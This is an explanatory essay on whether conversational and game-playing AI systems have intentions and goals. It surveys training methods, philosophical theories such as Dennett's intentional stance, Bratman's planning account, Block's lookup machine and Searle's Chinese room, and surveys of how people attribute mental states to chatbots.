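# Evidence of intentions and goal-directed rationality in conversational and game-playing AI

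## What intentions and goals are, and how the systems are built

An intention is a state, or a reason for acting, that commits an agent to bringing something about. People ascribe intentions to one another and now also to computer programs. Some of these programs are language models, neural networks that developers train to predict text and then usually train further to act as assistants. Others play games, and bluff, bargain and plan well enough to beat champions. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such programs really have intentions and what evidence would show it. Much of the difficulty is that the same behaviour often fits two explanations. The system may be acting to achieve something, or it may only be reproducing behaviour that came from people or from practice.

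Conversational AI can write replies that seem compassionate. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people in four experiments compared replies to short accounts of good and bad personal experiences. Some replies came from people and some from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI. Participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate, even when the human replies came from trained crisis-line volunteers in Toronto, and even when the replies were labeled as human or AI. Someone who received such a reply might well say that the writer wanted to comfort them.

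Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, offer a plainer explanation. They sorted the contents of consoling messages into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling and giving advice, and looked for patterns in their order. One template matched 83 to 90 per cent of the language models' replies, and 60 to 83 per cent in a sample held back from the search. A model that had learned a popular formula would earn high ratings without aiming to comfort anybody. Still, following a formula does not rule out an aim to comfort, since people who write condolence letters to a pattern usually mean them. In the first study, a shorter version of the template fitted about nine in ten of the models' replies and 61 per cent of the human ones.

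Pluribus, a poker program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat elite professionals at six-player Texas hold'em in 2019. Noam Brown, one of its two makers, explained its bluffing in mental terms. He told a reporter for Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* that the AI "knows" opponents will fold if it bets only on good hands. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), by Brown and Sandholm, describes a calculation. Pluribus first computes how it would act with every possible hand, balances its betting across strong and weak hands so that a bet reveals little about its cards, and then plays the hand it actually has. Its strategy does not adapt to the habits of particular opponents, so whatever "knows" means here, it covers only how any competent player would exploit a predictable bettor.

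### Intention, aboutness and goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses of the word. Suppose that on Monday a man intends to paint his kitchen on Saturday. This is an intention for the future, which he can have before he does anything about it. On Saturday he drags the table into the hall with the intention of clearing the wall. Here the intention is the purpose that explains his action. He also drags the table intentionally, but scratches the floor by accident. Most philosophers now treat intention as a mental state and explain the other uses through it. Followers of Elizabeth Anscombe disagree and hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it. Both sides can agree that an intention is more than a strong wish, since the man has settled on painting. This commitment is central to Michael Bratman's account of planning.

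A person can do something intentionally without intending to do it. In an example that goes back to Anscombe, a man whose job is to pump water into a house learns that the water is poisoned and keeps pumping. He poisons the inhabitants intentionally, though he neither intended nor wanted the harm. This matters for evidence about machines because a system might foresee an outcome and produce it without aiming at it.

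Philosophers use "intentionality", as distinct from "intention", for the property of being about something, which beliefs, hopes and fears have as much as intentions do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* contrasts two uses of the verb. In one, Jack intended to score when he kicked a ball. In the other, Jack "intended the bird as a blue jay", which in Husserl's idiom means only that he saw or thought of it as one, with no purpose involved.

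Arguments about language models can slide from the claim that a model's words are about something to the claim that the model has intentions. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has argued that a model's words really refer to things, because the model produces them by exploiting a mapping between its internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) answers that even if he is right, it remains open whether the model performs the mapping intentionally.

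Everyday explanations of behaviour also appeal to beliefs and desires. A woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes that it will rain. Staying dry is her goal, the outcome towards which her behaviour is directed. She shows goal-directed rationality because she chooses an action that suits her goal given what she believes, even if that belief turns out to be false. Having a goal differs from having a function. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that a heart can work well or badly but is not an agent.

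Not all useful behaviour pursues a goal at the moment it occurs. A commuter whose firm has moved may drive to the old office out of habit on the first morning, because a familiar junction triggers the turn that used to be right. Goal-directed action depends on what the agent expects the action to lead to and whether she still wants that outcome. Psychologists separate the two by making an outcome worthless and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Liljeholm (2021) warns against reading too much into the distinction. She argues that theories of goal-directed behaviour conflate how far an outcome depends on an action with how rewarding the outcome is, which makes them poor accounts of agency.

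### How developers train the systems

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the making of a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining, the network processes an enormous body of text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

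After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. To write a passage, the model produces one token, adds it to the input and repeats the process. Training compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the network's weights, the numerical strengths of its connections, to reduce the error. After training on trillions of words, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

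In the second stage, developers train the network on chosen examples of requests paired with good replies. People then rank replies, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they prefer. This further training often uses reinforcement learning, which makes actions followed by reward more likely. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer.

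Butlin argues that agency depends on whether a system's outputs affect its later inputs during training. In pretraining they do not, because the next passage of text is the same whatever the network predicted. The feedback also concerns only the token just guessed, so the network cannot learn to produce one word for the sake of what it makes possible later. He concludes that pure text predictors are not agents. He allows that a chatbot could choose words for their effects if it could predict a user's responses and evaluate where the conversation might go. Rewarding whole replies moves training partly towards this, since the early words of a reply constrain the later ones.

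To build a language agent, developers connect a language model to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and run it in a loop. The model writes a command, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the next command. The model's earlier commands therefore affect the situation it faces at later steps.

Game programs usually have this kind of feedback from the start. In reinforcement learning the program observes the state of the game, takes an action, and receives a number as reward. Training improves its policy, the rule (possibly random) by which it chooses an action in each situation. Butlin's main example is a program that learned Atari video games from the screen image and the score. It estimates a quantity Q(s, a), the total reward it can expect after taking action a in state s, and after each move it shifts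 the estimate in the direction of an error term:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received and γ is a discount on later rewards. The move leads to state s′, and Q(s′, a′) is the program's current estimate for the most promising action from there. Suppose that opening a door earns no points but leads to a room where picking up a coin ends the game with 10 points. All estimates start at zero, each update covers half the error, and γ is 0.9. The first time the program takes the coin, its estimate for doing so rises to 5. The next time it opens the door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate for opening the door rises to 2.25. The program learns to open the door because the estimate for taking the coin raises the estimate for the move that leads to it, even though opening the door earns no points.

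This method is "model-free", because the program doesn't store which states follow which actions. It resembles habit, because when the trained program reaches the door, it looks up a value that past reward has fixed. A "model-based" program learns which states follow which actions, looks several steps ahead and picks the action that begins the best sequence. Butlin counts both as agents, since both learned in a way that was sensitive to what actions lead to. In a later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), Butlin reserves a stronger notion, action for reasons, for programs that search ahead with a model. Readers who think a goal must guide a choice as it is made will want this stronger standard.

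In self-play, a program trains against copies of itself. Pluribus began by playing at random, with no record of human games. After each simulated hand, the training procedure calculated how much better or worse each alternative action would have done. It added these differences to a running total for each action, called "regret", and made the actions with the highest totals more likely. After eight days on one server, this had produced a blueprint strategy for the whole game. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also used self-play, to train a program for a real-time strategy game. The program was rewarded only for wins and losses, and after seven days of training on four graphics processors it was beating the best human players.

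Many programs add search during play. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues built Ataraxos for the board wargame Stratego (*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, 2025). One of its networks proposes moves and estimates the outcome, and another estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Before moving, Ataraxos samples possible arrangements of those pieces, plays candidate moves forward under each, and adjusts its policy for that one decision. Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board, relies even more heavily on search. According to *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), it searches in real time and takes its evaluation of positions from an ordinary chess program. Its moves are therefore hard to describe as habits formed by past reward.

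Computer scientists routinely call all these programs "agents", a word that can lead readers to assume the programs plan. The essay *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* describes a trained policy as a mapping from observations to probabilities over outputs. Calling that mapping an agent does not establish whether anything like planning goes on inside it.

### Rival explanations

Anyone who claims that a system has an intention has to exclude several simpler explanations. One is that the system is recalling similar text. In the crudest version of this explanation, a language model is a vast table of stored conversations, like the machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981. Millière and Buckner reject this version because models produce text that appears nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. They take more seriously the suspicion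 that models succeed mainly on cases close to their training examples. Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have made mistakes on reworded versions of the old question about a kilogram of metal and a kilogram of feathers. On this view, consoling someone is easy for a model because the internet contains many examples of people comforting each other. The explanation fails for Pluribus, which had no human games to copy.

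A model may also be role-playing. It may produce what a kind counsellor would say, as it can produce what a murderer in a novel would say, without holding either character's goals. Its words can be new and suit the situation, so evidence that it is not merely recalling text does not rule out role play.

For game programs, the more pressing alternative to goal-directed action is habit fixed by past reward. A program might bluff because bluffs in similar positions were rewarded during training, whatever this bluff would achieve now. Pluribus is hard to classify because it normally plays the first betting round from its stored blueprint strategy, then searches for a better strategy in the situation at hand.

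Finally, the goal may lie with the designers or in the prompt. Ovsyannikova and colleagues obtained their compassionate replies by asking the model for an empathetic response, so the aim of consoling began with them, and the model may never have had it. Butlin describes a clearer case, in which one program learns by reinforcement to pursue a reward and a second is trained only to copy its moves. The two behave alike, but the first makes its moves because they lead to the reward, while the second makes them because it was trained on the first program's moves. Butlin concludes that the copy is not an agent. His conclusion depends on the copy's history, however, and a critic who cares only about what the system can do now will not accept it. Nor does the fact that someone else supplied a goal show that a system lacks it, since employees often take on their employers' goals.

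### Useful descriptions and true ones

Daniel Dennett calls predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent the intentional stance. For example, saying that a thermostat "wants the room at 20 degrees" predicts its behaviour quite well, though few people think it is literally true. The stance can be useful whatever is going on inside the system. Millière and Buckner describe a similar disagreement among philosophers about language models. Some accept talk of a model's beliefs and desires as a convenient fiction, while others hold that if such talk best explains the behaviour, that is reason enough to believe it. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that agency depends on a frame of reference, so the same system may count as an agent in one frame and not in another. An experiment showing that a description is useful therefore needs further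 argument to show that it is true.

To predict a system's behaviour, it may be enough that attributing goals to it is useful. A chatbot that aims to comfort should try something else when its usual formula fails, while one that follows a template may repeat it. Moral responsibility seems to require more. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that only an agent that owns its commitments can be morally responsible, and that a language model's apparent intentionality is derived rather than its own. If so, people must bear the blame for a harmful answer. On some views, a being with desires of its own also has moral status, because it has interests that others can harm. Other views require consciousness, and Millière and Buckner caution that a system with some limited form of agency need not be conscious.

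## What theories of mind would accept as evidence

Two people who agree about every move a chess program made can still disagree about whether it intended to win, because they may have different views of what an intention is. Some philosophers think the right pattern of behaviour is enough for an intention. Others also want to know what goes on inside the system, how it came to work that way, or whether it is conscious.

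### Behaviour that makes sense

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, asks how someone playing against a chess computer might predict its moves. She could take what Dennett calls the physical stance and trace the electricity through its circuits. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions line by line, but by 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is to take the intentional stance, which means working out the most rational move and expecting the computer to make it.

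Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) sets out the procedure in steps. The player first decides to treat the computer as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given what it has had the chance to learn: the rules, the position of every piece, and perhaps that she never sees four moves ahead. Next she works out what it ought to want, which is checkmate and, on the way there, more pieces than she has. Finally, she predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true. If she leaves a knight undefended, but the computer would lose a rook a few moves after taking it, she should expect the computer to leave the knight alone. The method often cannot single out one move, but it narrows the options, because a typical position has many legal moves and perhaps half a dozen with any merit.

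If the computer takes the knight after all, the player can revise her account by supposing that it did not look far enough ahead to see the loss of the rook. People do the same with one another, questioning someone's information or priorities before his rationality. With enough revisions, though, the method would fit anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in his lecture room. One could say that it stays put because it believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. He rules the lectern out because the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit what everyone already knew, that it would not move. So an intentional description gains support when it predicts something that the observer could not easily have predicted without it.

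Dennett's claims for the method grew between the two papers. In 1971 he said only that ascribing beliefs and desires to the computer predicts its moves, and he dismissed the question of whether it really has them. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the method predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". To defend this, he imagined Martians who could predict everything on Earth from physics. They could foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he dialled to order 500 shares in General Motors. But they would miss a real pattern if they did not see that he could have placed the order in countless other ways with the same effect on the market.

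*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) uses a related argument against the claim that a language model "just" predicts the next word. The cognitive scientist David Marr pointed out that an information-processing system can be described by its purpose, the steps it follows or its physical parts, and that these descriptions do not compete. Showing that a model multiplies matrices therefore does not settle whether it also wants something.

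Even on Dennett's generous view, a chess program would not believe very much. He compares simple systems with a thermostat. Its mechanism could just as well control the water level in a tank, so its states are barely about temperature. If engineers gave the thermostat eyes, knowledge of geography and the ability to buy its own fuel, it would suit fewer other jobs, and people would have better grounds for saying it has beliefs about heat. By the same reasoning, a language agent that reads files and runs tests has more definite beliefs than a program that only plays chess.

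Robert Stalnaker defined belief and desire as a pair, in a passage that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, quote. Put in terms of a system, the definitions are:

- A system desires P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring P about in a world where its beliefs were true.
- A system believes P if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires in a world where P and its other beliefs were true.

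Belief and desire are each defined partly in terms of the other, so a single action can't show what a program believes or wants. A program that leaves its queen open to capture may want to win and have missed the threat, or it may have seen the threat and want to lose. An observer can tell which is true only by looking at how it plays in other positions. If the program wants to lose, it should keep giving pieces away even when the threats are obvious. If it missed the threat, it should protect the queen once the danger is only a move away.

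In Donald Davidson's version of interpretationism, an interpreter who starts from scratch has to work out what a speaker means and what he believes at the same time. If Kurt says "Es regnet" mostly when it is raining near him, she assumes he is usually right about the weather and takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. A chatbot that handles only text gives her little of this evidence, because it responds only to other text. A language agent gives her more, because when it writes that a file is missing, she can look for the file.

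Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply these views to Smallville, a simulated village that Park and colleagues filled with language agents in 2023. Each agent kept a written record of what it observed, and the language model GPT-3.5 used the record to plan the agent's day. The developers gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the residents, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans. Little besides the goal connects these conversations or explains why a party took shape. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that an interpretationist should say that the agent wanted to hold the party. On this theory, it makes no difference that the developers had typed the goal into the agent's description.

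### Commitment to a plan

Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), against some other philosophers, that intentions are more than combinations of beliefs and desires. If so, an observer who knew everything that a system believes and wants might still not know what it intends. A woman can want to play basketball this afternoon and also want to finish some work, without being irrational. Once she intends to play, she has settled the matter and normally stops weighing it up. Beliefs and desires also do not always determine a choice. A man might like two bookshops equally well and be able to visit only one on his way home. Nothing he believes or wants favours either shop, yet he can decide on one and then plan his route around it.

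Bratman describes how a man's decision to go to one shop rather than another affects his later reasoning. The man now has to work out how to get there, such as which bus to take. He rules out options that conflict with the plan, such as meeting a friend across town at the same hour. He also doesn't reconsider whenever he thinks of the other shop, though he would if he heard that his chosen one had closed. People need intentions like this because they have too little time to deliberate afresh at every moment, and because they and others have to rely on what they will do later.

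An observer can look for behavior that distinguishes what someone intends from what they only foresee. In Anscombe's example, a man pumps poisoned water into a house. If he intends the inhabitants to die, he should look for another way to poison them when the pump breaks, and he should refuse a new pump that filters the water. If he only foresees their deaths, he will accept any pump that works. Bratman makes a similar argument about two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to weaken the enemy's morale, and the other bombs a munitions factory knowing that civilians nearby will die.

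Bratman also argued that someone can aim at an outcome without intending it. He imagines an ambidextrous player playing two video games at once, each with a target to hit. She knows that the games are linked so that she cannot hit both targets, but she shoots at both because this improves her chance of hitting one. Her strategy is sensible, but if she intended to hit each target, she would be irrational, because she would be planning to do something she knows is impossible. So evidence that a program directs its behaviour towards an outcome is not enough to show that it has an intention in Bratman's sense.

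A game program that recalculates the best move every turn has no commitments of this kind, even if it beats champions. One could object that commitment is useful to agents that think slowly, and that a program able to recalculate in a second needs it less. Coding agents seem more promising, since they often write out a list of steps and then follow it. Whether the list works as an intention depends on what the agent does when a step fails or another option looks better.

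### A machine that looks up its replies

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Ned Block described a machine meant to show that good conversation is never enough for intelligence. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the person replies, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way until the hour is up. It could discuss grief or chess as well as its programmers could, only by searching a list. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it. If he is right, a machine could also say everything that a person with intentions would say without having any intentions.

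Nobody could build Block's machine, because its list of conversations would be too long. If a conversation were only a hundred words long, and each word had only ten sensible successors, the list would need 10¹⁰⁰ entries, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block knew this, but he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so the machine only had to be conceivable. His argument is weaker as advice about evidence, because any real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must be using something more compact than a list. Dennett makes a similar point about the brain, which is finite yet copes with an almost unlimited range of sentences and situations, so it must represent them economically.

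Researchers can also check whether a network is looking answers up. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) describes a small network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, the kind of sum in which four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. The network first memorised its training examples and did badly on new sums. After much more training it answered new sums correctly, and the researchers found that it had replaced the memorised answers with a general method. A network that starts out rather like Block's machine, relying on stored answers, can therefore learn to calculate them instead.

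### Representations inside the system

Block's argument suggests examining a system's internal workings, and representationalists would do so anyway. Jerry Fodor thought that everyday psychology predicts people's behaviour so well because beliefs and desires are real structures in their heads. On his view, to intend something is to have an internal representation of it that plays the right part in causing behaviour. The representation must have parts that the thinker can recombine, so that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. Some evidence counts against language models by this standard. Goldstein and Levinstein mention the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned that A is B fails to infer that B is A.

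Fred Dretske began from information. Smoke carries information about fire, and in his strict definition a state carries the information that p if, in the right background conditions,

P(p | state) = 1

Other philosophers require only that the state make p more probable. Neither condition is enough for a belief, because beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a frog's brain state occurs whenever a fly passes and sometimes when a bee does. If the state means whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and can never be wrong. Dretske responded to this problem in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) by arguing that a state is a belief if, through learning, it came to control the animal's movement because of what it indicates. On this view, an investigator has to show that a state tracks some fact, that it affects behaviour, and that it came to do so because it tracks that fact.

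*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) uses a less demanding standard, defining a belief as a representation of how things are and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved, or a ranking of such states. It finds good reasons to view many AI systems as agents with both. *Are language models rational?* (2024) warns that many representations are not beliefs, even in a mind that has beliefs. For example, a person can picture snow without believing it is snowing. A belief is a state that is correct only if the world is as the state represents it.

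Intentions and beliefs differ in what should change when they don't match the world. Anscombe compared a shopper's list with the list of a detective who follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper should change what is in the basket, while the detective should correct his list. Finding that a chess network represents checkmate in six moves therefore does not show that it aims at checkmate, because the representation might be a forecast. To show that the representation works like an intention, a researcher would have to find that the network chooses moves to bring about the checkmate and keeps doing so when the opponent gets in the way.

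Even belief has proved hard to identify in language models. Herrmann and Levinstein, as described by Millière and Buckner, propose that a belief-like state should track the truth, be logically consistent, be readable in the same way across different topics, and guide what the model writes. Levinstein and Herrmann tested popular probes, which are small classifiers that read information from a network's activations. Probes trained to detect true statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements, so they had apparently learned to detect something that only tends to accompany truth.

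### What a state is for

Teleological theories, which Ruth Millikan developed in the 1980s, use a mental state's history to explain how it can be in error. A toad has a brain state that responds to small, dark, moving objects. Natural selection kept that state because toads that had it caught more flies, so its function is to detect flies. The state is in error when something else triggers it. For Millikan, a desire is a state whose function is to help bring about what it represents. On a similar account of intention, a record of how a system was produced would be evidence about what it intends.

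Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training counts as selection. Training keeps arrangements of weights that reduce error and discards others, as natural selection keeps traits that help animals survive. Unlike random mutation, training moves the weights in a direction that lowers the error, but they think this difference is irrelevant because in both processes it makes sense to say that a part is doing its job or failing at it.

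Philosophers disagree about what training selects for in language models. Butlin has objected that training a network to predict the next word gives its states the function of tracking text, not the world. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a model predict text. For example, a model that grasps some physics does better at continuing a physics textbook. Mollo and Millière, as reported by Millière and Buckner, point to the later stage of training, in which people prefer factually accurate replies. What training selects for is clearer in a game program that learned from wins and losses, since its training kept whatever helped it win. Even then, the program might have a function without having intentions, as a heart does.

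The teleological view implies that two identical systems can differ in what they think and want. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him that walks home and greets his friends. He concluded that the copy would have no thoughts because it had no history. Many philosophers find this incredible and take it as a reason to reject such theories. Butlin's two game programs are a similar case, in which one learned to pursue a reward and the other learned to copy the first one's moves.

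### Language models against these standards

Goldstein and Levinstein check language models against conditions from several theories of representation and find strong evidence that the models represent the world. Researchers have read facts from networks' activations and edited those activations to change the output in the expected way. The best-known case is a network that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves.

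Patel and Pavlick tested whether the language model GPT-3's concepts were related to one another in the right way. They showed it grids of zeros containing a single 1 and told it where the 1 was, using examples from only some directions. GPT-3 could then name the other directions, even when the grids were rotated so that the usual labels no longer applied. In another experiment, Musker and Pavlick asked GPT-4 whether various objects counted as, say, a mop. Like people's answers, GPT-4's depended more on an object's shape and how someone used it than on what its maker intended. Musker and Pavlick hesitate to say that GPT-4 reasons with a causal model of mops, because they had only its answers as evidence.

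Goldstein and Levinstein are much less sure that language models have the dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require. They reject the objection that producing text is too limited to count as acting, because a person who could only write could still want things. Coding agents also break a task into parts, test their work and revise it when a plan fails, and it is natural to describe them as having beliefs about the code and intentions about what to do next. But users supply the goals, many sessions begin with no memory of earlier ones, and small changes of wording can alter what a model does. Its apparent goals may be an inconsistent mix produced by training, developers' instructions and users' requests. Goldstein and Levinstein expect representationalists to settle the question more easily than interpretationists, because researchers can inspect everything inside a language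 model.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue from everyday judgments, rather than from a theory of mind, that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs and desires. They call this claim the Whole Hog Thesis. As Millière and Buckner explain the argument, people reliably recognise when someone has answered a question, and they should trust the same judgment about ChatGPT. If someone asks it for help with a weekend in Paris, it answers and suggests things to do. On this view, answering and suggesting make sense only as the acts of something with beliefs and intentions, so anyone who accepts that ChatGPT answers should accept that it has them. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) objects that Cappelen and Dever do not explore what ChatGPT's communicative intentions could be. When it recommends the Louvre, does it intend the user to go there, or only to be pleased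 with the reply? A sceptic can also reject the first step of the argument and say that ChatGPT produces answers in the way that a calculator does.

*Three frameworks for AI mentality* distinguishes "deep" mental concepts, such as nausea, which depend on particular bodily machinery, from "shallow" ones, such as belief and desire, which people apply mainly on the basis of stable behaviour. A language model could then have beliefs and intentions, perhaps of a minimal kind, without having emotions. The paper also raises a problem for the role-play account. An actor playing an angry man only pretends to be angry, but really does intend to seem angry. If a model is playing a part, something has to explain how it keeps the part up while it searches the web and answers new questions. Training on human text might explain this without an intention, though according to the paper this explanation is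 more convincing for early, erratic models than for today's consistent assistants. The paper recommends treating belief as a matter of degree along several dimensions, such as how readily a state responds to evidence and how widely the system uses it in reasoning.

### The Chinese room and consciousness

John Searle would have accepted none of this evidence. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagined himself in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to match the shapes with other shapes, which he passes out and the people outside read as excellent answers. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. If he is right, it cannot by itself produce intentions either, because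 an intention has to be about something. His argument is broader than Block's because it applies to every program, however it works.

The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say he would be running a second mind whose understanding he does not share. They can add that no single neuron understands Chinese either. Other critics proposed connecting the room to cameras and mechanical arms, so that its symbols were linked to the things they stand for. Many language models now process images, and Google's PaLM-E combined a language model with a robot arm that could fetch a bag of potato chips on request. Searle thought a camera would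 only supply more symbols. He allowed that a machine could think if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but he gave no behavioural test for those powers that a computer program could pass.

Searle later tied aboutness to consciousness, and held that an unconscious mental state must be one that could in principle become conscious. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss two other views that link mental states to consciousness. On the hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be happening, so a system without feelings wants nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel counts conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a belief, so a system with only the right behaviour and reasoning would be a borderline believer.

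Most theories of desire do not require consciousness. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that someone could act from duty and take no pleasure in it, and that people who met intelligent aliens could learn what the aliens wanted before finding out whether they were conscious. Psychologists also explain behaviour by unconscious motives, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who have these motives are conscious, and Searle's principle allows conscious beings to have unconscious motives.

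If intention and desire do not require consciousness, the question of AI moral status becomes pressing. Desire-satisfaction theories of welfare hold that a subject's life goes better when it gets what it wants. On these theories, if the party planner in Smallville really wants its party, cancelling the party would be bad for the agent, whether or not it could feel disappointed. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents do have wellbeing, and that this does not depend on consciousness. They do not claim to have proved it, but they think the uncertainty alone should change how people treat such systems.

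One can accept that the agent has desires but deny that it can be better or worse off, by holding that only a conscious being can be. According to Millière and Buckner, Butlin would deny that the agent has desires at all. He thinks that desires require a coherent set of goals that the system has learned and uses in its reasoning, whereas the designers of most language agents simply specify the goals. It would also be awkward if a line in a file were enough for a desire, because a developer could then improve the agent's life by replacing the party in that line with something that has already happened.

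| Theory | Evidence demanded | Evidence that makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism (Dennett, Davidson) and Stalnaker's paired definitions | Behaviour that makes sense, in many different circumstances, as serving the same goals in the light of the same beliefs | What the system is made of, how it works inside and who supplied its goals |
| Intention as commitment (Bratman) | Signs that the system has settled on a plan: it looks for means, drops options that clash and does not reopen the question without good reason | How strongly it wants the outcome, or how often it succeeds |
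| Representationalism (Fodor, Dretske) | Internal states that represent facts or outcomes and cause behaviour in the right way | Sensible behaviour that has some other cause |
| Teleological theories (Millikan) | A history of selection or training that explains what a state is for | Exact similarity to a system with a different history |
| Block's argument | A process that works replies out instead of retrieving them | The quality of the conversation alone |
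| Searle's argument | The causal powers of a brain | Any behaviour, and any program that produces it |
| Cappelen and Dever's direct argument | Everyday cases in which the system answers, suggests or explains | Details of how the network computes its replies |
| The hedonic theory of desire | A disposition to feel pleasure at the outcome | Pursuit of the outcome without feeling |

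## Evidence from conversation: imitation tests, social reasoning and meaning

People who chat with a computer program often feel that it is trying to do something, such as cheer them up or avoid a question. To judge how strongly this feeling supports the presence of an intention, we need to know how often people have it when there is none.

### What observers see

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed students a short silent film in which two triangles and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens and shuts. They asked 34 of the students only to write down what happened. One student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but the others described the shapes as living things, usually people, and often made the large triangle a bully. The shapes had no wants, and any purpose in the film came from Heider and Simmel, who had arranged the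 movements.

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966, had a similar effect on people with only a few rules. It looked for a keyword in the user's sentence and rearranged the sentence around it, so that "I am unhappy" came back as "How long have you been unhappy?" If it found no keyword, it printed a noncommittal reply such as "Please go on". Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, began chatting with it and soon asked him to leave the room. The episode alarmed him, but she may have wanted privacy without thinking that ELIZA had intentions, as people do when they write in a diary.

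In recent surveys, whether people attribute intentions to chatbots depends heavily on the question. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey from the summer of 2024 in which 410 American adults rated how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states, on a scale from 1 to 100. States related to intelligence, including planning, choosing and deciding, averaged 59, while feelings such as hope and fear averaged 12. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey from that November in which 470 Americans rated forty capacities of language models on a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings for "having intentions" correlated with those for emotions and free will, and this group averaged below 2. Americans apparently thought that chatbots could plan and decide but had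 little capacity for intentions, which is odd because planning something normally means intending it.

Chen and colleagues also showed most of their participants a video, less than five minutes long, presenting language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants who saw the companion video averaged 2.15 on the group of items that included intentions, against 1.62 for everyone else. All three videos gave the same account of how models learn from data, so the difference came from the presentation.

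People may also not mean what they say about chatbots. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* separates ironic attributions, like a reader's sympathy for a character in a novel, from unironic ones, which the speaker would stand by if questioned. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, divides attributions of consciousness more finely, from pretence to delusion, and notes that the same sentence can express any of these attitudes. Some people clearly are sincere. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom said they had at some point believed a chatbot was conscious. Unprompted questions and gradual changes of tone seem to have persuaded them more than expressions of sympathy did. The sincerity of others is harder to judge. According to a review cited in *The Embodied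 Hijack*, users regularly ascribe intentions to systems that they admit have none.

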